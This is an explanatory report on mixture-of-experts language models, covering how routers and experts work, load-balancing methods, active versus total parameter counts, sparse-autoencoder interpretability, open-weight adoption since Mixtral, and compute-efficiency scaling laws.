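# Mixture-of-experts architectures in open-weight models: why adoption has risen and what it changes for oversight

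## How a mixture-of-experts model works

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). A small learned function, the router, scores the experts and selects which ones run. A dense model, by contrast, uses all its parameters, the learned numbers that make up the network, for every token. Nearly all the largest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are now MoE models. For example, V4-Pro (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token.

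Developers like the design because it lets them make a model larger without a matching increase in computation. It also complicates testing, interpreting and regulating the model because, unlike in a dense model, the parts of the network that run depend on what the user types.

The mixture-of-experts design predates the language models that use it. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) described a system of separate networks that learned to divide a vowel-recognition task into parts, each easy enough for a very simple network. Such early systems usually ran all their experts, so adding experts added computation. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to run only a handful of experts per input out of as many as several thousand, which made models of up to 137 billion parameters possible. *Switch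 Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) described models that ran only one expert per input and had up to a trillion parameters. Two papers published in January 2024 set the pattern for today's open-weight models. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) described Mixtral 8x7B, a downloadable model from the French company Mistral AI with eight large experts in each layer, and *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) made the case for many small ones.

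### The part of the network that changes

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Mixtral), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Mixtral). After the final layer, it converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens' vectors, so that the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix that widens it (to 14,336 numbers in Mixtral), applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another learned matrix that returns it to its original width. Researchers usually call the numbers in the widened vector the network's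 neurons.

Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector that runs up through the whole stack the residual stream: each part reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. At any height, then, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that the parts below have added. If h is the stream entering a layer, the layer computes

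$$u = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h' = u + \text{FFN}(u),$$

where FFN is the feed-forward block and h′ goes on to the next layer.

An MoE model changes only the second equation. It replaces a dense layer's single feed-forward block with several parallel blocks of the same shape, each with its own parameters, and puts a router in front of them. Every token still goes through the same attention. Mixtral replaces the feed-forward block in all 32 layers; GShard, an earlier Google system, did so in every other layer.

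Experts add their outputs to the stream, so when an expert does not run, the token's vector simply contains what the other parts have added. The network therefore gives a usable output whichever experts run, and a researcher can switch an expert off and still have a working model to measure.

### One token through four experts

The router is about as simple as a learned function can be. It holds one vector of parameters per expert, and the score of expert i, written s_i, is the dot product of that vector with the token's vector u. In Mixtral the routers of all 32 layers together come to roughly a million parameters, about two thousandths of one per cent of the model. Top-k routing then keeps the k experts with the highest scores. A softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, turns the surviving scores into weights that sum to one, and the layer adds up the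 chosen experts' outputs in those proportions:

$$h' = u + \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i\, E_i(u), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} e^{s_j}}$$

Here E_i(u) is the output of expert i and g_i is its weight. Jiang and colleagues use this version for Mixtral, with k = 2.

Take a layer with four experts, and a token to which the router gives the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0.

| Expert | Router score | e to the power of the score | Runs? | Weight |
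|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.39 | yes | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | yes | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.11 | no | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.37 | no | 0 |

The first weight is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, and the second is 0.27. Suppose the token's vector has only two numbers, and that expert 1 outputs (0.5, −1.0) and expert 2 outputs (2.0, 0.4). The layer multiplies the first output by 0.73 and the second by 0.27, then adds their sum, about (0.90, −0.62), to the stream. All of the saving in computation comes from not running experts 3 and 4.

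A small change in an expert's score can cause a jump in the output if it changes which experts are selected. If expert 3's score rose from 0.1 to 0.99, the output would not change, but at 1.01 expert 3 would replace expert 2 and receive its weight of 0.27. Shazeer and colleagues called these jumps "theoretically scary" but reported that they had not seen them cause problems in practice.

Designs differ in whether the softmax comes before or after the selection. Dai and colleagues apply it to all the experts first and keep the top values unchanged, so the same token would get weights of 0.64 and 0.23 and the layer's contribution would be a little smaller. The order matters much more when k = 1, because a softmax over a single score always gives a weight of 1, and training then could not correct the router's bad choices. Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured that a router needs to compare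 at least two experts to learn. Fedus and colleagues found that one expert was enough when they took the softmax over all the experts and multiplied the chosen expert's output by its probability.

In the first few layers of its V4 models, DeepSeek uses a fixed hash function instead of a learned router. The function depends only on the token's identity, so a given token goes to the same experts in those layers whatever the surrounding text.

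### Why routers collapse, and how developers stop them

Training adjusts the router and the experts together, without anyone assigning a subject to each expert. The model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error, called the loss. The program then uses the gradient of the loss to move the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. An expert that did not run for a token had no influence on the prediction, so it receives no gradient from that token.

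At the start of training, the experts are random and the router's preferences among them are arbitrary. An expert that happens to get more tokens improves faster. Its outputs then become more useful than the other experts', so the router learns to score it higher and sends it even more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues observed this self-reinforcing drift towards the same few experts, which later papers call routing collapse. If the drift continues unchecked, the model stores many parameters but trains only a few of them.

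An uneven load also wastes hardware. Developers spread the experts of a large model over many processors, and the other processors sit idle until the one holding a popular expert finishes. Some systems give each expert a fixed number of places per batch (the group of tokens processed together). In the scheme of Fedus and colleagues, if a batch of 1,000 tokens is split over four experts with a "capacity factor" of 1.25, each expert has about 312 places. Tokens beyond that limit skip the layer and continue along the residual stream unchanged. In their experiments, fewer than 1 per cent of tokens typically skipped the layer when the load was well balanced.

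The older remedy is to add a second loss that penalises uneven routing. Shazeer and colleagues used two such losses, together with random noise in the router scores, and Fedus and colleagues simplified them into one. After each batch the training program works out two numbers for every expert: f_i, the fraction of tokens that went to expert i, and P_i, the average probability that the router gave it. The program then computes

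$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where N is the number of experts and α sets the strength, and adds the result to the ordinary prediction loss.

Suppose that, with k = 1, the first of four experts receives 70 per cent of the tokens and an average probability of 0.55, while the other three each receive 10 per cent and 0.15. The products f_i P_i sum to 0.43, and multiplying by N = 4 gives 1.72, compared with 1.00 for perfectly even routing. The fraction f_i comes from counting tokens and has no gradient, so the penalty changes the routing through P_i, with a gradient proportional to f_i. This gradient is seven times as large for the first expert's probability as for any other's. Since the probabilities sum to one, reducing the first expert's probability raises those of the others.

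This second loss is a problem because it is unrelated to predicting text. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load without visibly harming the main objective. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that a small α let the routing collapse, while a large one kept the load even but notably reduced model quality. The two papers tested different architectures, so their results do not flatly contradict each other, but the later ones gave researchers at DeepSeek a reason to look for a balancing method that does not alter the gradient.

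Their alternative gives every expert an adjustable handicap, or bias. It works as follows:

1. Every expert starts training with a bias of zero.
2. For each token, the layer adds each expert's bias to its score and picks the top k by these biased scores.
3. The layer weights the chosen experts' outputs by their original scores, leaving the bias out.
4. After the batch, the training program counts the tokens that each expert received and compares the count with the average.
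5. It lowers the bias of every expert above the average by a small fixed step, raises the bias of every expert below it by the same step, and goes on to the next batch.

The worked token shows the effect. Imagine that expert 2 has been overloaded and expert 3 neglected for 500 batches in a row, with a step of 0.001, so that their biases stand at −0.5 and +0.5. Expert 2's score of 1.0 becomes 0.5 and expert 3's score of 0.1 becomes 0.6, so expert 3 now runs in its place. Its weight, however, comes from the original scores of 2.0 and 0.1, which give 0.87 to expert 1 and 0.13 to expert 3. The bias gets the neglected expert some practice without exaggerating its say in the output. (The example adds the bias to the raw score, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the method. Wang and colleagues first squeeze the scores into the range from 0 to 1, where a step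 of 0.001 goes further.)

Wang and colleagues compared the two remedies on models trained from scratch. They measured imbalance as the excess load on the busiest expert, relative to an even share and averaged over layers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better.

| Model | Remedy | Perplexity | Excess load on busiest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | added loss | 9.56 | 72% |
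| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | added loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | bias | 7.92 | 4% |

The method improves prediction by well under 1 per cent, but it improves balance by a large amount, which is the better reason to use it. The step size needs some care, because at 0.0001 the biases adapted too slowly early in training, and at 0.01 they fluctuated later. These models are small by current standards, but DeepSeek still uses the bias in its V4 models, which are several hundred times larger.

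A method called Expert Choice gives every expert the same number of tokens by letting each expert pick its tokens from the batch. But whether an early token gets a place then depends on the tokens that come after it, so a model that is supposed to predict those later tokens can learn to infer them from the assignment. For a nine-layer model with 16 experts and an average of two per token, Wang and colleagues calculate that about 50 bits per token could leak, more than enough to identify the next token. The bias method avoids this because it uses only the load of earlier batches.

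Load balance is averaged over many tokens from many texts, so a model can be almost perfectly balanced and still send most of one document to a few experts. DeepSeek adds a small extra loss in V4 to prevent extreme cases of this within a single sequence. An even load also does not mean that the experts have learned different things. Li (2026) notes in a survey of the field, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, that an even load suits the hardware, while useful specialisation may well be uneven.

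### Fine-grained and shared experts

When a layer has only eight or sixteen experts, each one processes a wide mixture of material. Dai and colleagues identified two problems with this. A single expert must store unrelated kinds of knowledge in the same parameters, and several experts end up learning the same common knowledge, because processing tokens of every kind requires it.

They address the first fault by making the experts smaller. For example, a layer might have 16 experts, of which two run. Splitting every expert into four, each with a quarter of its neurons, gives 64 experts, of which eight run. The layer stores the same number of expert parameters and does the same amount of expert arithmetic as before, but the router can now choose from 4,426,165,368 possible sets of eight experts instead of 120 possible pairs. These smaller experts are called fine-grained experts.

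The remedy for the second fault is to set some experts aside as shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router. Shared experts can hold common knowledge, so the others, called routed experts, can learn something narrower. The router picks one fewer routed expert for each shared expert, which keeps the computation constant. In the example, one shared expert leaves 63 routed experts, of which seven run, and this still allows about 553 million combinations.

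To test the two changes, Dai and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens. Their model of 2 billion parameters matched a 2.9-billion-parameter model built on GShard's older design, which had 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. It also came close to a dense model with the same total number of parameters, which they treat as the upper limit for an MoE model of that size. The comparison is DeepSeek's own and the models are very small, but other developers have since widely adopted smaller experts. Shared experts have had a more mixed reception. DeepSeek keeps them in V4, but Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Li cites as a counterexample, has none. It has 128 fine-grained experts in a layer, runs eight for each token, and relies on balancing over very large batches to let common abilities form among the routed experts. Smaller experts also increase traffic between processors,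 because each token has to visit more experts, often on different processors.

The word "expert" refers to different things in different models. In Mixtral, an expert is one of eight full-sized feed-forward blocks, while in a fine-grained model it is a small part of such a block and always works alongside several others.

### Counting parameters and training compute

An MoE model has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the learned numbers, which a computer must store to run the model. Its active parameters are those that process one token. The activation ratio is the number of active parameters divided by the number of total parameters. In a dense model the two sizes are the same, so the ratio is 1.

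Jiang and colleagues give the total size of Mixtral 8x7B as 47 billion parameters, although the name suggests 56 billion (eight times seven). The total is lower because the experts share the rest of the model, as its published dimensions show. Each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or 176 million parameters. With eight experts in each of 32 layers, the experts total 45.1 billion parameters. The shared parts (attention, the routers, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back) add only 1.6 billion.

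| Part of Mixtral 8x7B | Stored | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (eight stored and two used in each layer) | 45.1 billion | 11.3 billion |
| Attention, routers and token tables | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Total | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |

The "7B" refers to Mistral 7B, a dense model with the same architecture except that it has one feed-forward block per layer. It has about 5.6 billion parameters in its feed-forward blocks and the same 1.6 billion elsewhere as Mixtral, or 7.2 billion in all. Mixtral has eight times as many feed-forward parameters but only one copy of the attention parts and token tables, so multiplying the whole of Mistral 7B by eight overstates Mixtral's size.

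By the same reasoning, the number of active parameters in other models is roughly the number that every token uses, including shared experts, plus the routed experts' parameters multiplied by k and divided by the number of routed experts. For Mixtral, that is 1.6 billion plus two eighths of 45.1 billion, which again gives 12.9 billion, an activation ratio of 28 per cent. The active parameters change from token to token and from layer to layer, so a long text can use far more parameters than the active count, and the other 34 billion in Mixtral are not spare.

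Active parameters also govern how much arithmetic training takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as a multiplication or an addition. To process a token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, hence two FLOPs. Working out the gradients afterwards costs about twice as much again, hence four more. This gives the standard rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

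The formula for training compute uses the active parameter count because an expert that does not run for a token does no arithmetic for it in the forward or backward pass. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models, on 32 trillion tokens with 13 billion active parameters. The formula gives 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Using the total of 284 billion parameters instead would give 5.5 × 10²⁵, about 22 times too much. The result is still an estimate because it leaves out the arithmetic that attention does to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also covers only the tokens included in the count, so compute from later rounds of training has to be added separately.

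### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Their basic unit is the feature, a concept such as "this is French" or "a date" that the network represents as a direction in the space of its vectors. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that.

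In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active much of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers at about 31 per cent of its strength on each neighbour. The network can tolerate this interference because rare features seldom occur together. The paper left open whether large models behave in the same way.

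A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. The leading explanation for this observed behavior is superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has neurons. There are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so most neurons take part in representing several.

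A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder expands a vector from inside the model into a much longer list of candidate features, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total activity in the list, so the SAE learns to describe each vector with a few features at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to language models and found the resulting features more monosemantic than those of comparable methods. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge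 in both text and pictures. The SAEs still left up to 35 per cent of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

SAEs are now also available for open-weight MoE models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, both dense and MoE. For the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, it includes an SAE for each of the 48 layers, and each SAE has 64 times as many features as the model's vectors have dimensions. The input to an SAE on the residual stream is the sum of everything the layers have added to the stream, so finding a feature there does not by itself show which expert added it.

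## How widely open-weight developers have adopted the design

When Mistral AI released Mixtral in December 2023, most prominent open-weight models were dense, and several developers kept releasing dense models through 2024. Since the start of 2025, almost every large open-weight release has been an MoE model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, lists 18 key open-weight releases from February 2023 to August 2026. Five of the eight released before 2025 are dense. Nine of the ten released since are MoE models, and the other, Alibaba's Qwen3, is a family of dense and MoE models whose largest is an MoE model.

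Lambert picked the releases he considers important, which favours large models. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers a shorter period more fully, with ten releases between 27 January and 17 February 2026. Eight are MoE models with 80 billion to a trillion total parameters, and the other two are dense models with about 3 billion each.

### Major releases since Mixtral

The table covers the largest or best-known releases. The column of experts chosen counts routed experts but not shared ones. For Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4, the table gives only parameter figures.

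| Weights released | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Activation ratio | Routed experts chosen | Share of routed experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 | 3.1% |
| Apr 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% | 1 of 128 | 0.8% |
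| Apr 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | 8 of 128 | 6.3% |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 | 2.1% |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | 4 of 128 | 3.1% |
| Feb 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | 8 of 256 | 3.1% |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 | 1.6% |
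| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | 1.8% |
| Oct 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% | – | – |
| Oct 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% | – | – |
| Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | 1.8% |
| Dec 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% | 8 of 256 | 3.1% |

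The last four rows fall within seven weeks. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Mistral released Large 4 two weeks later, having trained it for three more weeks after a preview, according to Stanciuc (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi blog describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that the company trained the existing network further, so its row repeats K3's sizes. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December. Its expert counts come from TrustList's *Ergo launch*, a business directory entry that draws on Amazon's model card.

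The two newest models in the table are also the two strongest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December using the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Examining the most capable open-weight models therefore requires examining MoE models.

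### How the activation ratio changed

Most of the fall in the activation ratio came in the year between Mixtral (28 per cent) and DeepSeek-V3 (5.5 per cent). The later models in the table have mostly stayed between 3 and 5.5 per cent, with no clear trend. Qwen3-235B is above that range at 9.4 per cent, but Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, is within it at 4.3 per cent (17 billion active parameters out of 397 billion). The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fully open-source model from November, is slightly above the range at 6.1 per cent (23 billion out of 375 billion).

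Model size, however, has kept growing. Kimi K3 stores about 60 times as many parameters as Mixtral and uses eight times as many for each token.

Developers have usually lowered the ratio of active to total parameters by adding experts while using the same number for each token. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 had 160 routed experts and GLM-5 has 256, but both use eight of them plus one shared expert. Z.ai also made the layers somewhat wider. According to Raschka, total parameters rose from 355 to 744 billion, while active parameters rose from 32 to 40 billion. The ratio therefore fell from 9.0 to 5.4 per cent. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a clearer example, a Korean model whose developers raised the number of routed experts from 192 to 256 and kept active parameters at 33 billion.

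Not every developer has moved towards more and smaller experts. Meituan cut the number of experts in its LongCat 2.0 model. The American start-up Arcee AI adopted DeepSeek's general design for Trinity Large but used coarser experts, which Raschka says helps the model process more tokens per second. Trinity Large still uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, so a model with coarse experts can also have a low activation ratio.

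### Why the share of experts differs from the share of parameters

The activation ratio is higher than the share of experts chosen in every row that gives both, because it also includes attention, the token tables and any shared experts.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published dimensions show how far a model's total parameters can exceed those it uses per token. Each expert is so small that it narrows the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,072 instead of widening it. An expert has three matrices of that shape, which hold about 66 million parameters in total. With 384 routed experts in each of 61 layers, the routed experts hold about 1,547 billion parameters, nearly the whole model. The six chosen in each layer hold about 24 billion in total. Since the model uses 49 billion parameters per token, the other 25 billion must belong to parts that always run.

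For each token, the router selects 1.6 per cent of the experts, but the model uses 3.1 per cent of its parameters. This matters in practice to an examiner because two tokens that share no routed expert in any layer still pass through the same 25 billion parameters, about half of those each token uses.

Llama 4 Maverick has the widest gap in the table between the share of routed experts it uses and the share of parameters it uses. It routes each token to one of 128 experts but uses 4.3 per cent of its parameters, because it also has a shared expert and half of its layers contain an ordinary dense feed-forward block.

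The share of experts used and the share of parameters used can move in opposite directions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 announcement describes the model as sparser than its predecessors, and it does use a smaller share of its experts for each token, 1.8 per cent against 2.1 per cent for K2. But the share of parameters used rose from 3.1 to 3.7 per cent. Details in the Kimi K3 model card explain the rise. K3 compresses each token's vector to 3,584 numbers before the routed experts process it, so each expert has only about 33 million parameters. Each token uses sixteen of these experts in each of 92 layers, for a total of 49 billion parameters. The other 55 billion active parameters are used for every token, and they alone exceed K2's entire active count, which Li gives as 32.6 billion.

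Comparing raw expert counts can be misleading because experts differ in size between models. One expert in Mixtral has 176 million parameters, more than five times as many as one in Kimi K3. The sixteen routed experts that run in a layer of K3 together have as many parameters as three Mixtral experts.

### Who still releases dense models

The largest dense model on Lambert's list is the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from July 2024. Meta switched to MoE with its next generation, Llama 4. Mistral released a dense flagship, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, after Mixtral, and later returned to MoE for its largest models.

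The dense releases that remain are small or medium-sized:

| Developer | Dense models | Sizes | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 0.6 to 32 billion | 2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 2026 |
| Google | Gemma 3 | 1 to 27 billion | 2025 |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 2025 |
| Nanbeige | Nanbeige 4.1 3B | 3 billion | Feb 2026 |
| Cohere | Tiny Aya | 3.35 billion | Feb 2026 |

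Alibaba's model names distinguish mixture-of-experts models from dense ones. "Qwen3-235B-A22B" gives the total and then the active parameters, while the name of a dense model, such as Qwen3-32B, includes only one parameter count.

Nanbeige and Cohere both aim at people who run models on their own computers, where memory is usually the main limit. An MoE model has to store all its experts even though it uses only a few for each token. The division by size is not strict, however. Arcee's Trinity Nano is an MoE model with 6 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also an MoE model, competes directly with dense models of 14 to 32 billion parameters.

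### What people download and what they run

Downloads measure adoption better than a list of releases, which gives a model with a hundred downloads the same weight as one with a hundred million. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models from November 2023 to March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading weights. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75 per cent of the downloads, and the 7-to-9-billion class alone for 33.8 per cent. The report classifies MoE models by total parameters, so a large model with few active parameters is not counted as small.

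Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of 23 May 2026. They leave a comparison of MoE and dense models to future work, but the architecture of all 70 models is known, so they can be roughly divided between the two.

| Total parameters | Downloads of the top ten | MoE models in the top ten | MoE share of those downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 299 million | 0 | 0% |
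| 1–5 billion | 844 million | 0 | 0% |
| 7–9 billion | 650 million | 0 | 0% |
| 10–50 billion | 276 million | 2 | 32% |
| 50–100 billion | 87 million | 1 | 18% |
| 100–250 billion | 78 million | 8 | 87% |
| Over 250 billion | 119 million | 8 | 79% |

The 70 models had about 2.35 billion downloads in total. MoE models accounted for about 11 per cent of these, and dense models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for 76 per cent. MoE models dominate above 100 billion parameters, where the only dense models in the top tens are versions of Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all from 2024.

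Alibaba meets much of the demand for small models. In February 2026, six of its dense Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads. All models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined had 32.8 million.

Cumulative totals favour old models, and Llama 2 from 2023 is still in the top ten of its class. To correct for age, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same number of days after release. Some MoE models score very high on this measure. Gpt-oss-120b had 20 times the tenth-ranked model's downloads after 180 days, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in a class where dense models used to dominate, had almost nine times as many after 60 days. The dense Qwen3.5-4B had only four times as many after 60 days, but the tenth-ranked model in its class had 1.5 million downloads at that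 age, which puts Qwen3.5-4B at about 6 million. MoE models are becoming more popular in the middle sizes, but there is little sign of this yet among the smallest.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests, which tend to load small models repeatedly. Lambert and Brand acknowledge this, but argue that their other usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show similar trends. That argument is reasonable for their main subject, the shift from American to Chinese models, but it does not hold for the split between small dense and large MoE models.

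Their own figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies, suggest the opposite. The figures show each developer's share of the tokens processed by the ten most used open models each month. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, both MoE models with 671 billion parameters, reached 75.6 per cent in June 2025. By January 2026 DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1 per cent, but Xiaomi's had risen from zero to 27.2 per cent with MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter MoE model released the month before, giving the two companies a combined 58 per cent. Meta's share fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, despite the release of Llama 4, which is also an MoE model.

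OpenRouter's figures are also biased, towards models that are too large for most people to run at home. They exclude someone who runs a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop all day. Small dense models clearly lead in downloads, and probably in the number of copies that people run on their own machines, while large MoE models process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, the one hosting service with published data. Neither measure captures how much a model is used when a company downloads it once and serves it to millions of customers from its own computers. Hugging Face records that as a single download.

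## Why developers choose it: the costs and savings

A developer planning a large training run usually has a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of weeks, which limits the FLOPs it can use. Within that limit, it can train a dense model or an MoE model with the same number of active parameters. The MoE model normally predicts text better, but it needs more memory, machine time and data.

### Efficiency leverage

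Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measure the saving with a ratio they call efficiency leverage:

$$EL = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}}$$

C_MoE is the compute spent on training an MoE model, and C_dense is the compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of 2 means the MoE model reaches that loss with half the compute.

The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. It first found suitable learning rates and batch sizes for each architecture, because an MoE model trained with a dense model's settings would look worse than it is. It then varied one design feature at a time, in training runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

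Tian and colleagues found that the share of experts that run for each token mattered most for efficiency. They kept the number of running experts fixed and enlarged the pool to as many as 256. Loss kept falling as the share shrank, down to the lowest they tried, 0.8 per cent. Leverage, the compute advantage over a dense model, also grew with the training budget. Making the experts smaller helped up to a point and then hurt. Other design choices made little difference, and a single shared expert was usually enough.

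From these runs the team fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the results of large training runs from those of small ones:

$$EL = \hat{A}^{\,1.23 \,-\, 0.0761 \log C \,-\, 0.117 \log G \,+\, 0.0167 (\log G)^2}, \qquad \hat{A} \approx A + 0.016$$

A is the share of experts that run, counting shared experts, and is different from the activation ratio. C is the training compute. G is the granularity, which is twice the width of the token's vector divided by the inner width of an expert, so a higher G means smaller experts.

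For a model that runs 3.1 per cent of its experts, with a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10²² FLOPs, the exponent is 1.23 − 1.67 − 0.42 + 0.21, or −0.65. (The logarithm is to base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity, the bases that reproduce the published prediction.) Raising 0.047 to that power gives a leverage of about 7.2. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Share of experts that run | Leverage at 10²⁰ FLOPs | Leverage at 10²² FLOPs |
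|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 6.3% | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11 |

Because the formula adds 0.016 to A, the gains level off. At 10²² FLOPs, the predicted leverage never exceeds about 14, however many experts the developer adds.

Tian and colleagues tested the sevenfold prediction on two models trained on the same trillion tokens: Ling-mini-beta, an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. By the standard formula, training took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs for the MoE model and about 3.7 × 10²² for the dense one. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the MoE model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks against 44.0 for the dense model. Some individual scores differed much more, with the MoE model leading by 16 points on one coding test and trailing by 12 on BBH, a collection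 of hard reasoning tasks.

This is good evidence for a leverage of about seven at that scale. It is weaker evidence for the largest open models, which are trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOPs, thousands of times the largest amount in the fit. The law also counts only theoretical arithmetic operations and rests on the assumption that the effects of the design choices are largely independent.

### What later studies confirm and revise

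Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) confirm the main trend in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, using about 150 models trained at Amazon. At every fixed compute budget, their fitted loss kept falling as the designs became sparser, up to the limit of the range they tested, where about 98 per cent of the parameters are inactive for any one token. Splitting experts more finely also helped at first, but the measured losses flattened or rose slightly between a fourfold and an eightfold split, which agrees with the earlier finding that experts can be too small.

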